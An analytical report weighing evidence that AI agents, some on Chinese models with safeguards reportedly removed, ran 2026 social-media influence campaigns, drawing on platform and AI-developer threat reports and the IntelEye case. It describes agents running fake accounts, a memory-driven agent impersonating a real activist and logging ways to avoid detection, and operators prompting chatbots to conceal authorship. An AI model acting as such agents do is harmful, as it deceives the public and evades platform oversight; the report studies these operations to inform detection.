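In a separate chapter on AI and security, Meta defined agentic models as systems that can autonomously plan, carry out tasks with many steps and adapt to feedback. It reported that it had not yet seen attackers use these abilities "extensively at scale". This statement covers fraud and hacking as well as influence operations, and it could be true even if attackers had run a few experiments or one fairly large campaign. Meta's definition is also stricter than the one in the Times report, which required only that agents operate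 software and complete tasks on their own. A crude program that opened accounts and posted without adapting to the response might meet the newspaper's definition but not Meta's.

These qualifications make Meta's report compatible with the officials' phrase "one of the first times", since early cases would be expected before use became extensive. But the report does not confirm that claim or support the newspaper's broader "first-of-their-kind", because Meta did not say whether anyone had run an agent campaign before.

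Scale is harder to reconcile. Hundreds of agents and thousands of accounts may look small to Meta, which in the same report described a fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages. Timing also matters, because IntelEye's campaign ran over the summer and much of it probably fell outside the period Meta mainly covered.

Meta still judged that its detection methods worked against AI-enabled operations, though it expected the size of operations and how quickly they adapt to matter more in future. Meta has good evidence about the networks it caught but can say much less about those it missed, and it has an obvious interest in showing that its defences work.

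### TikTok's counts

TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to the news site Khusoko (2026). In the second quarter, TikTok US removed more than 14 million and prevented the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts, according to *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026). A few thousand accounts opened by agents would not noticeably change these totals.

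SecurityLab (2026), a Russian computer security news site, pointed out that people run some fake accounts, so a fake account is not necessarily a bot. TikTok's separate reports on influence operations are more useful because they list countries, methods, and numbers of accounts and followers. But SecurityLab complained that they don't show how long a network went unnoticed or how many people saw its posts before TikTok acted.

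One of these reports described a network from Kazakhstan whose six accounts had almost 493,000 followers, about six times as many as the Iranian accounts that Meta removed. The operators gained this following by taking over pages that were already popular, then filled them with criticism of US foreign policy.

The Times reported that TikTok and Meta had both described AI being used to create accounts as well as content. This is closer to the officials' claim than Meta's passages on automation, which don't mention account creation. But "creating an account" can mean anything from generating a profile photo to completing the whole registration without human help. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reported in July that TikTok would test ways to detect accounts posting AI-generated spam about politics, money and medicine. TikTok evidently expected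 more of these accounts, but the label "AI-generated spam" describes the content and doesn't specify who or what posts it.

Platforms also differ in how much they stop and disclose. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, tested whether fake comments would appear on advertisements. After 72 hours, Instagram had 340 percent of the expected number and TikTok had none. The centre called reporting across the major platforms inconsistent and singled out TikTok for publishing detailed information on covert operations. A campaign may therefore be missing from the public record because a platform blocked it, overlooked it or chose not to describe it.

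### Fewer posts on X

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the American national security contractor Two Six Technologies, found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. It also concluded that operators were "not widely adopting AI agents to create new accounts". These findings seem to contradict, more than any others, the officials' description of agents opening accounts at a speed and scale that people could not easily match.

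The company trained machine learning models to find accounts that shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material without admitting a government connection, and that either posted automatically or misrepresented who ran them. In each of the three years, the models found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country. Because the number fluctuated without a major rise, the company inferred that operators were reusing old accounts rather than using agents to create new ones in bulk. It suggested that the operators might lack the skill to use agents for this, or that X's defences might be stopping them.

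The accounts had also begun to behave more like people. They posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Meta noticed a similar move away from bulk posting in Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation it tracks, whose operators added several smaller campaigns to their high-volume one.

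The study could easily have missed the kind of campaign that the officials described. If agents had opened 500 accounts, the increase would have been hard to notice in a total that already varied by thousands. The models' average precision was 86 percent, so about 14 of every 100 accounts they flagged were flagged wrongly. Their recall was 83 percent, so they missed about 17 of every 100 accounts they should have flagged.

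The choice of accounts matters even more, because the company excluded "burner" accounts made to push one story and accounts that discuss only another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China. A Chinese agent posing as a voter in Ohio and complaining only about Congress would fall outside the study. The study also leaves out every Iranian account and anything on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. The company provides its full report only on request, which makes the method harder for outsiders to check.

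The study is compatible with the officials' claim. They described a few campaigns as early examples, which could exist while most operators carried on as before. The study is better evidence against a broader reading of the Times headline, that Russia and China had generally turned their influence operations over to agents. On X, at least, the accounts it tracked were moving towards fewer posts and better pictures.

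### Recorded Future on Iran

The threat intelligence company Recorded Future published *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* on 16 July 2026. The report concluded that AI had very likely accelerated Iran's existing capabilities "rather than creating new ones". AI had helped Iran most in propaganda, by letting it produce material faster and with more polish.

One example was Storm-2035, an Iranian network that used to promote Scottish independence and other divisive causes in the West. Within 24 hours of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February, it had switched to defending the Iranian government. Some of its accounts created content under invented identities with AI-generated profile pictures, while others liked, shared and commented. It was still operating after Meta had removed accounts earlier in the year. The Jerusalem Post reported on what appears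 to be the same network, citing a Clemson University study that found at least 61 accounts and 59,403 original posts on X. Neither the number of posts nor the quick change of subject requires an agent, because an operator can give a team new instructions overnight and a chatbot can help with the drafting.

In another campaign, 47 fake accounts drew more than 40 million views with AI-generated scenes of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families. Researchers at the company Cyabra thought that hundreds of the videos came from only two or three prompts. A little human work had therefore produced a lot of material, but nothing in the description shows that software chose the message or managed the accounts.

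Recorded Future relied on security reports, social media, Iranian state media and activists' investigations, and acknowledged that internet blackouts in Iran had left large gaps. It published two months before the Times report, and its sources may not have included what US intelligence knew. Its comments on AI agents were mostly predictions that they would help Iranian hackers hide who was behind an attack.

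Recorded Future's conclusion and the officials' claim also concern different kinds of novelty. Iran has operated fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter since 2010, according to PolitiFact. If agents began to open and run such accounts, Iran would have a new way to do something it could already do, and Recorded Future might still describe that as acceleration.

Recorded Future and Two Six disagree more sharply about volume. Recorded Future described Iran flooding the internet with synthetic content faster than platforms could moderate it, while Two Six found Russian and Chinese accounts posting less. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for Graphika, had found, like Recorded Future, that AI-enabled campaigns were producing more material, faster. The findings differ partly because a country at war has reasons to publish as much as it can, and partly because Recorded Future included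 videos from state media and diplomats' accounts, while Two Six followed covert accounts on one platform.

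## The Israeli company that confirmed using agents

The Times named only one of the four operators, the Tel Aviv company IntelEye, and its co-founder Maor Sellek answered on the record. Sellek could describe directly how the campaign worked, which officials have to infer from the traces a campaign leaves. But he also had an interest in making the work look harmless.

### A small company with NSO veterans

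Sellek, Ziv Haba and Oshrat Kakon Faribai founded IntelEye in 2023, and it joined Israel's company register on 1 June that year, according to Startupim, a directory of Israeli startups. Sellek is chief executive and head of technology. Sellek and Haba had worked at NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. The US government blacklisted NSO after investigators tied Pegasus to human rights abuses.

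IntelEye sells software that collects and analyses material from the open internet and the dark web, and markets it to governments, police forces and companies. Its listed uses include de-anonymization, or working out who is behind an anonymous account. In *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, Gee (2024) described the company's work as direct, offensive intelligence, some of it done at the Israeli government's request. Such work involves gathering information about people rather than trying to change their opinions.

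Gee also found the company inconsistent about its backers. One co-founder had named NSO's former chief executive, Shalev Hulio, as an investor, but another IntelEye official later said Hulio was not a shareholder and refused to clarify. The disagreement does not directly concern the agents, but it is a reason to want documents as well as the company's statements.

The Israel Innovation Authority's *INTELEYE LTD*, a profile by the government agency that supports technology companies, lists seven employees. The figure is undated and may be too low for 2026. If it is roughly right, seven people working eight hours a day would have had a little over three minutes a day for each of 1,000 accounts, with no time left for the company's other work. They could have posted a comment or two from each account by hand, but not kept up many conversations. So it is plausible that software did most of the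 commenting.

### What the official alleged and what Sellek replied

A US security official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts to discuss Israel's election of 27 October 2026. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

Sellek accepted that the company had used agents but rejected the official's description of the work. "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," Sellek said, in a statement that The Jerusalem Post reprinted. Sellek said the company had used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for "defensive research and testing", to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to get better at detecting such misuse.

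According to Sellek, IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave autonomous agents control of them, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement but were not very successful.

This last admission is hard to interpret. The comments may have been poor, readers may have ignored them, or platforms may have hidden them before many people saw them. A weak result also suits a company accused of meddling in an election, because it implies the campaign did little harm. But IntelEye sells AI products, and its chief executive gained nothing commercially by telling a newspaper that its agents had done badly.

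It is also unclear from Sellek's phrase "models with insufficient safeguards" whether IntelEye removed any safeguards. Officials said most of the operators had done so, but IntelEye may have found that DeepSeek's models would write political comments for fake accounts without modification.

### Bought or created

The official and Sellek disagree about where the accounts came from. If IntelEye bought them, its agents skipped one of the six stages, so the case doesn't fully fit the officials' phrase "every stage". The Israeli site ynet's summary of the story said the company had used agents to "take over" a thousand accounts. That could suggest hacking, but the number matches the working accounts Sellek described.

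The two main versions may differ less than they seem to. An investigator who sees thousands of new personas appear might reasonably say that agents created them, even if the underlying accounts were older and the agents only changed the names and pictures. The sellers may also have used their own software to register the accounts in bulk, in which case the accounts were created automatically, but not by IntelEye's agents.

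On this point Sellek's version is somewhat more convincing. Sellek was in a position to know, and buying 10,000 accounts is unflattering to admit, since operating them would break the platforms' rules no matter who had registered them. The purchase also fits the reuse of old accounts that Two Six Technologies found on X. But Sellek may have preferred this version because buying accounts sounds more ordinary than building a machine that can get past a platform's registration checks.

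The failure rate does little to show whether the company bought the accounts or its agents opened them. Nine out of ten accounts did not work, which could easily happen with cheap ones from an account farm. But platforms also block many accounts at registration or soon afterwards, so agents that opened their own could have had a similar failure rate.

The platforms could probably tell from their own records whether the accounts were bought or opened by agents. Purchased accounts would tend to have been registered before the campaign, and would show a new password, a new device and logins from a different place after they changed hands. Accounts opened by agents would probably have been registered close together and run on the same equipment from the start. If IntelEye bought the accounts, it could also produce an invoice to show this.

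### How much of the campaign the agents ran

Sellek's account and the official's allegation together cover some of the six stages in detail and others hardly at all.

| Stage | What is known about IntelEye |
|---|---|
| Planning | No sign that agents chose the topic or the audience |
| Obtaining accounts | Bought, according to Sellek; created by agents, according to the US official |
| Building personas | Not described; purchased accounts may have come with names and pictures |
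| Producing content | Agents produced comments, and the accounts posted for and against Netanyahu |
| Posting and replying | Agents commented on posts; no evidence of longer conversations |
| Coordinating and adjusting | Not described |

The evidence is good for only two stages, producing content and posting it. Even there, "agent" may overstate what the software did, since a fixed script connected to a model could have posted the same comments. Sellek, who as a head of technology should know the difference, did call the agents autonomous. A log showing that the model itself chose which posts to answer, or when not to reply, would be stronger evidence than Sellek's description.

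The case is more impressive as an example of how little people had to do. Buying accounts takes a few hours or days, however many are ordered, and after that, according to Sellek, the agents had control. The purchase therefore barely weakens the claim that the campaigns needed very little human involvement. IntelEye is better evidence for that claim than the Iranian accounts, which a few people could have run by hand.

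How fast the agents worked is unknown. Neither Sellek nor the official gave a figure, and a thousand working accounts might have left a thousand comments or a million. The case also doesn't show who was first, because an operator can confirm what it did without knowing whether someone else had done it earlier.

### Research or a campaign

IntelEye's business makes the research explanation plausible. The company sells police forces a way to identify the people behind anonymous accounts, and it will lose customers if agents run more and more of those accounts. It therefore has a commercial reason to learn what agent-run accounts look like, and running some is a direct way to do that.

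It is harder to see why the research had to be so large or so public. Anyone can send a model requests to test whether it will write propaganda, as Quelle and colleagues did. Testing detection is a better reason to use real platforms, because a researcher needs to see which accounts get caught, and some signs of coordination only appear in a large network. But researchers could have answered many of the same questions with a few hundred accounts arguing about football, without involving voters in the weeks before an election.

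Posting on both sides could have several explanations. A tester might want to know whether the model would argue for either camp, and might also balance the comments to avoid favouring a candidate. An operator who wanted to inflame the debate would also write for both camps. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns* reports that researchers at FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks fictitious accounts, describe foreign interference networks as working in roughly this way, radicalizing people, drawing out reactions that might otherwise have stayed private and then amplifying them.

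It is also possible that nobody chose the politics. An agent told to increase engagement might write whatever suited the post it was replying to, praising Netanyahu under a supporter's post and attacking him under a critic's. The replies would look balanced, or like a plan to stir up both camps, even though they only reflected the posts the agents happened to find.

In IntelEye's case there is no obvious beneficiary, whereas a one-sided network at least suggests who benefits. FakeReporter also found more than 100 fake Instagram profiles that attacked Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich and supported another politician, Itamar Ben Gvir. Avi Blizovsky cautioned on the Israeli science site Hayadan that even consistent support for a candidate does not prove that the candidate ran the accounts, and that coordination does not prove who ordered or paid for them.

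Defensive research and influence campaigns can also overlap, and they may not be the only two options. A company that sells to governments might run a trial to improve detection and then discover that it has built something a client would pay to use. Or it might have wanted thousands of active accounts for gathering intelligence, such as by reading members-only groups, and used the comments to make the accounts look real. Both scenarios are guesses.

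The agents' instructions would be the best evidence. An agent's goal has to be written in text or code, whereas a manager can tell an employee in person to make people angry and leave no record. Instructions to argue each side and record which accounts were blocked would support Sellek, while instructions to find the angriest threads and make them worse would support the official. A research plan written before the accounts began posting would also help, as would contracts, results that IntelEye had shared with a platform, or proof that it deleted the accounts after the test.

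The answer also affects whether IntelEye belongs in this story. If the work was a test, it showed what agents could do but was not an influence campaign. If it was an attempt to sway voters and the accounts were bought, it was a campaign, but agents did not run all of it. IntelEye fully fits the officials' claim only if Sellek misdescribed both the purpose of the work and the purchase of the accounts, and if agents also handled the stages that nobody has described.

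Even if the comments were a test, they misled the people who read them, who could not have known they were taking part in one. Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior applies regardless of the operator's motive.

### The response in Israel

Israeli news sites picked up the story within a day or so but added little evidence of their own. Walla, ynet and The Jerusalem Post relied on the Times for their accounts of the campaign. Walla reported both IntelEye's confirmation that it had used DeepSeek and its denial, under a headline that grouped Israeli companies with Iran and China as operators of autonomous campaigns.

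The police were already worried about Israeli technology companies almost four weeks before the Times named IntelEye. On 23 August, Meir Turgeman and Israel Wolman reported on ynet that Boaz Balat, the head of the police investigations division, had sent such companies an unusual letter. It warned against using bots, fictitious accounts and false information to create an artificial impression of support in the coming election. Balat wrote that companies that ignored a real suspicion of this could be legally liable.

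The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, tracked foreign attempts to manipulate elections, while a police intelligence unit called Matzpen looked for people and groups doing so inside the country. An Israeli company posting about an Israeli election would therefore seem to be a matter for Matzpen. In June the state comptroller had found that Israel had no national policy on foreign influence operations and no authority responsible for them, but that finding did not cover domestic companies.

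The Shin Bet and the police both announced removals in the last week before the vote. The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet deletes online accounts linked to election interference* reported on 22 October that numerous accounts had been removed because their activity could have allowed foreign influence. The Shin Bet named no company. *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears* (Turgeman, 2026) reported that the police announced on 25 October that Matzpen had gotten two networks removed from X and Facebook.

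Nothing in these announcements connects the removed accounts to IntelEye. It is unclear whether the police, prosecutors or any platform acted against IntelEye after the Times report.

The lack of a known case against the company would not clear it. Police told Turgeman that they could identify and disrupt only a small proportion of those involved, and that for now they were prioritizing stopping harmful activity over finding and prosecuting everyone behind it. That makes sense in the days before an election, but removing an account does not establish who bought it or what its operator told it to do.

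If prosecutors took up the case, IntelEye's purpose could matter more to them than to Meta. Police said that fraudulent accounts and automated networks designed to manipulate public opinion could amount to impersonation or forgery, depending on the circumstances. If IntelEye could prove it was only running a test, it might be able to rebut a claim that it meant to manipulate public opinion, but it would still have to explain the accounts.

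## Earlier operations in which people used chatbots to draft content

According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, security researchers thought the agent campaigns stood out from years of AI-generated text, photos and videos. The best evidence about that earlier use comes from AI developers' reports, which mostly support this distinction. People usually obtained the accounts and decided on the message, and the models wrote the text. But at least one operation had apparently automated its posting by 2024, and by 2026 some operators were running agents on commercial models.

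### Five operations in May 2024

*AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI's first report of this kind, described five operations that the company had disrupted over three months. Two came from Russia, and one each from China, Iran and Israel.

| Operation | What the model did | What people or ordinary software apparently did |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar (Russia) | Wrote replies to particular Telegram posts; helped fix the code of a posting program | Chose the themes and supplied at least a dozen accounts; the program probably did the posting |
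| Doppelganger (Russia) | Wrote comments in five languages; translated and edited articles | Wrote the Russian originals, chose memes and videos, ran the websites and accounts |
| Spamouflage (China) | Summarized social media posts; wrote articles and comments; helped fix website code | Wrote most of what the accounts posted, and ran them |
| International Union of Virtual Media, or IUVM (Iran) | Wrote and proofread articles, headlines and website tags | Ran the website; software probably added the tags |
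| Zero Zeno (Israel) | Invented personas by age, gender and location; wrote posts and the replies to them | Obtained accounts, replaced the ones that platforms disabled, moved accounts between topics |

OpenAI could see the work in the middle column on its own servers, but it had to infer much of the rest from the accounts and websites where the text appeared.

Of the six stages, the models contributed most to producing content. Zero Zeno, run by the Israeli political marketing firm STOIC, also used them to build personas, and Spamouflage used them for some of the reading that goes into planning. In the five cases, OpenAI did not report any model obtaining an account or deciding what a group of accounts should do next.

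Bad Grammar came closest to running by itself. Its operators asked the model to fix code that apparently automated posting on Telegram. They then had it write replies to particular posts, some in the voices of invented Americans from both sides of politics, and their accounts posted the results. Such a setup can run unattended without being an agent, so automated posting of machine-written comments was probably at least two years old when the Times report appeared.

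Some of the mistakes suggest that nobody read the output before it went online. Bad Grammar's accounts posted messages in which the model had refused to write a comment. The tags on one IUVM article included part of the model's reply to the operator, probably because software had copied the output straight to the site. Other mistakes look more like carelessness by employees. Doppelganger attached a comment about Ukraine to footage of Gaza, and several Zero Zeno accounts with the same face answered the same post.

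The extra output did not bring the operators an audience. OpenAI rated each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. None scored above 2, a rating for operations that are active on several platforms but do not reach real communities. IUVM's TikTok account had ten followers. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it", according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*. Agents that post more often do not necessarily solve that problem, and by Sellek's account IntelEye's agents did not solve it.

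### Whether Iran misused an agent in August 2024

The Times itself, citing Kyle Chan, reported that agents made by companies like OpenAI had been misused before, "including by Iran, as early as August 2024", which would make the 2026 campaigns look less new. The date matches OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), which concerned Storm-2035. That network later switched to defending the Iranian government during the war.

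OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT to write long articles for five websites that posed as progressive or conservative news outlets. They also used it to write short comments in English and Spanish, which they posted through a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. They produced some of these comments by asking ChatGPT to rewrite other users' posts.

OpenAI's fuller case study, *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), adds that the operators looked for tips on getting more engagement. One of them asked for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's.

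Neither description mentions an agent. ChatGPT produced content and did a little research, but nothing suggests that it opened accounts, logged in to them or posted anything, so "agent" is the wrong word for what OpenAI described. The sentence in the Times is a paraphrase, so Chan may have said something broader, such as that Iran had misused OpenAI's tools.

Correcting the word makes the newspaper's headline slightly easier to defend. If Iran had run a campaign with agents in 2024, the article would have contained a possible counterexample to its own "first-of-their-kind" claim. Other counterexamples could still exist. The correction doesn't affect the officials' statement, which concerned only agents built on Chinese models.

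Storm-2035 was using much the same method ten months later. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes operators who asked ChatGPT in Persian for batches of short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the comments on X, posing as residents of the countries the operation targeted.

### A network that kept office hours

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented an operation it called PRISONBREAK, which used AI mainly for pictures and video. Its report, *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), traced more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

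On 23 June 2025, while Israel was still bombing Evin Prison in Tehran, one of the accounts posted a video that seemed to show the strike on the entrance. The video was AI-generated, but several international news outlets republished it as real. About half an hour later, the accounts began telling people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. The researchers concluded that the operators probably knew about the attack beforehand. They thought an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one most likely ran the accounts, but they could not prove it.

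Several signs suggest that people ran the operation. Posting picked up between about 9:30 and 10:30 a.m. Tehran time and started to decline after 6:30 p.m. At least three quarters of the posts came through X's desktop site, although most people use the phone app. Fittarelli and colleagues interpreted this pattern as a sign of a professional team working at its workstations. Some of the editing also looks rushed and done by hand. In one supposed recording of a protest, the chanting stops for about three seconds and a voice, presumably the video maker's, can be heard in the background.

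This evidence isn't conclusive, because a script can be set to post only during office hours, and an agent that controls a browser would also use the desktop site. But someone who set the hours to fool investigators would probably have chosen the evening, when more people have time to post. Most likely, AI helped produce the content and people did the rest. Somebody obtained the accounts in 2023 and barely used them until January 2025, which suggests patient planning.

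Most of the posts drew little interest from real users, though one call to free the prisoners got 46,000 views. The operators tried to spread their posts by sharing them in large discussion groups on X and tagging news organizations. The prison video was much more likely to reach people once journalists had mistaken it for real footage.

### Drafting in 2026

Operators kept using chatbots this way after agents became available. Less than a month before the Times report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the operation behind the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank whose network Meta also removed. Its operators asked ChatGPT in Russian for posts promoting the institute's articles and for replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter platform. They told the chatbot to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. They also used it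 to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels and to summarize the channels' posts.

OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from other sites. One article about migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI described AI as a "supporting tool" in this operation. That fits how the work was divided, since people built the institute and planned the campaign while ChatGPT wrote the advertising. The channel summaries may have helped with coordination, but a person had to ask for them and decide what to do next.

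China-linked operators asked for more help with automation. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes how they prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to draft posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also records requests for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social networks. If the code worked, it would have done a task that people used to do by hand. OpenAI would not have seen it running, because it would have run on the operators' own computers.

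Iranian state propagandists made heavier use of a chatbot for planning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes three Claude accounts and ties each to a different Iranian propaganda institution. One belonged to what its operators called a "cognitive warfare" command room, based in a seminary in Mashhad.

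The operators had Claude draft campaign plans, doctrine manuals, sets of personas and databases of targets. The manuals explained how to run the operations, including when to amplify a post. Claude also turned government intelligence bulletins into material in six languages, and the operators planned to expand to 20. Anthropic judged that the planning work would otherwise have required a fully staffed office.

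People still did much of the other work. The Mashhad group had dozens of activists repackaging material from Iran's security services, and it paid to promote the results across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic rated the three operations together at 3 on the Breakout Scale, higher than any of the five operations from 2024, partly because channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards carried the content.

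This division of labour is almost the reverse of the one in the Times report, where agents opened accounts and posted but there was no evidence that they did any planning. Iran may have used both methods in the same months. Neither Anthropic nor the Times linked the propaganda institutions to the Instagram accounts posing as Americans.

A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write content and manage employees. The campaign depended heavily on AI but still needed a newsroom of human staff. The operator supplied talking points for a local radio station, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Claude also wrote job descriptions and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operation scored its staff's articles for political content, then asked Claude which employees to keep or fire.

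### Agents and pipelines on a commercial model

Some of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report did much more than draft content. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce invented news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Other steps turned the text into videos, and a second script scheduled them on YouTube months in advance. Anthropic described this as semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight. The operation needed as little human attention as the 2026 campaigns, which ran "with minimal human interaction", according to Frenkel and colleagues. But it had no agent, because the scripts followed a set routine and Claude only filled in the words.

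A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts and made each look like an ordinary user for a while before using it in the operation. It also profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Claude wrote much of the software and rewrote news articles for a fake outlet. The case shows that an operator with custom software and a commercial model could reach the scale of the agent campaigns, which reportedly involved thousands of accounts.

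The clearest example of an agent was Viktor, built on Claude and shared by members of a network that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Viktor kept long-term memory files of approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The operators had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

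Anthropic wrote that Claude supported every phase of this operation. The operation therefore challenges the newspaper's "first-of-their-kind" description more seriously than Storm-2035 does, and its lasting memory and live conversations go beyond anything the officials described. But Claude's support for a phase does not mean that it handled the phase, and people kept much of the coordination. A committee approved material, and editors passed their work to managers for review. Anthropic also disrupted the network during roughly the same months as the 2026 campaigns, so it is unclear which came first. The operation again does not contradict the officials' statement, because Claude is not a Chinese model.

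The case complicates Chan's argument that open models allow a new level of autonomy, because Viktor worked with considerable autonomy on a closed model until Anthropic banned the accounts. Open models had the advantage that no developer could ban their users. Viktor was also not the first sign of a commercial model doing more than writing. In a 2025 case reported by Infosecurity Magazine, Claude had decided how and when fake accounts should engage with real people.

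### What developers can and cannot see

A developer's records are unusually good evidence of what operators intended. The Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles to Claude. In the Storm-2035 case, OpenAI's records linked a set of news sites to a set of social media accounts for the first time. A developer may also catch an operation while people are still preparing it, before there is anything for a social network to find.

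AI companies can see much less once the text leaves the chat window. Anthropic wrote that its visibility "ends once it's live". OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) likewise acknowledged that the company does not always know how operators distribute what its models write. This matters because posting is one of the stages that agents are supposed to have taken over. In Kenya, an operator repeatedly asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets. That request would look the same to Anthropic whether a person, a script or an agent running on another model was going to post them.

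Operators can also divide the work among several models. In one example from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a Chinese influence operator asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations". OpenAI tied this user to Chinese law enforcement. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models.

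Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that ChatGPT refused some of the user's requests, but related efforts continued with other tools. OpenAI had no logs from the local models and learned of them through the user's paperwork. The published reports don't show whether those models only wrote text or also operated the fake accounts. The operation involved hundreds of people, so it doesn't fit the claim of very little human involvement, but agents could have handled part of it.

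Anthropic says it publishes its most notable cases, and a company that chooses cases this way would be unlikely to leave out an agent running a whole campaign. OpenAI's 2024 reports mention no such agents, which is fair evidence that the company had not caught anyone using its models this way, but weak evidence about operators who ran open models privately, as those the officials described did. An earlier agent campaign of that kind might appear in a developer's records only if someone involved also asked a commercial chatbot for help, as the Chinese user with the progress reports did.

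## Earlier systems that automated more than writing

Operations that used chatbots only for drafting are weak precedents for the 2026 campaigns, because people still ran the accounts. But by the end of 2025, reporters, governments and companies had described software that opened fake accounts, ran thousands of them or chose which posts they should answer. If one of those systems did everything the 2026 agents reportedly did, the newspaper was wrong to call the campaigns "first-of-their-kind." The officials' narrower statement about Chinese models is harder to disprove.

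### Thousands of profiles for hire

In the second half of 2022, undercover journalists met an Israeli consultant who called himself Jorge. They claimed to represent an African leader who hoped to postpone an election, and Jorge asked for about 6 million euros. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) identified Jorge as Tal Hanan and described the software he demonstrated, Advanced Impact Media Solutions (AIMS). Hanan said it held more than 30,000 fake profiles.

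Each profile had a full invented identity. According to The Guardian's *Disinfo black ops* (2023), AIMS could create accounts on Twitter, LinkedIn, Facebook, Telegram, Gmail, Instagram and YouTube, and Hanan said the bots had phone numbers verified by text message. Some also had credit cards and Airbnb accounts. The profiles used photographs of real people. The photograph for "Canaelan", supposedly a man from Sheffield, was of a Dutch journalist who teaches schoolchildren that a bot could steal their identity.

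Hanan had been selling this kind of automation since at least 2017, when he offered a "Semi-Auto Avatar creation and network deployment system" to Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy. By 2022 AIMS could also generate text. Hanan typed in "Chad", "president", "brother" and "Déby", asked for ten negative tweets and had them twelve seconds later. One contained the phrase "president of Chad brother Déby", so the program seems to have pasted in the keywords without accounting for how they were related.

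An associate of Hanan's told the reporters that one operator could handle 300 profiles. At that rate, 30,000 profiles would need 100 operators, roughly the number of employees Hanan claimed to have. Four operators could have looked after the 1,000 or so working accounts that IntelEye says its agents ran in 2026. The 300-profile figure comes from a sales pitch, and an operator with that many profiles could hardly have held many real conversations. Even so, it weakens the argument that a few people could not have managed a network of about a thousand accounts.

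The reporters checked some of what they heard. They asked Hanan to spread a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous online, had died, and traced the resulting hashtag to find more of his accounts. The Guardian, Le Monde and Der Spiegel identified about 2,000 AIMS bots on Facebook and Twitter, about a fifteenth of the number Hanan claimed. The bots had taken part in disputes, most of them apparently commercial, in about 20 countries. Daily Maverick's *Hacks, bots and blackmail* (2023) also reports that journalists verified the group's ability to run campaigns through fake accounts. Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

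AIMS automated much of the work of keeping up fake identities, but people still ran the campaigns. They devised the stories, typed in the keywords and hacked the email and Telegram accounts of political targets. Somebody apparently also staged real events, including a leafleting campaign near the Eiffel Tower, to give the bots material.

An even older precedent may be SANA, a dashboard described in files that the hacktivist group Digital Revolution leaked in March 2020. The files came from a Russian contractor that had worked with the FSB, one of Russia's main intelligence agencies. According to Gizmodo, the files say SANA could generate fake profiles and spread content at scale. This is evidence of what the contractor's software could do, which is weaker than evidence that anyone used it in a campaign.

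### How Meliorator opened an account

Meliorator has the best technical description of any earlier system. Affiliates of the Russian state broadcaster RT used it to run fake accounts on X. US, Dutch and Canadian agencies described the software in the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), which includes excerpts from its code.

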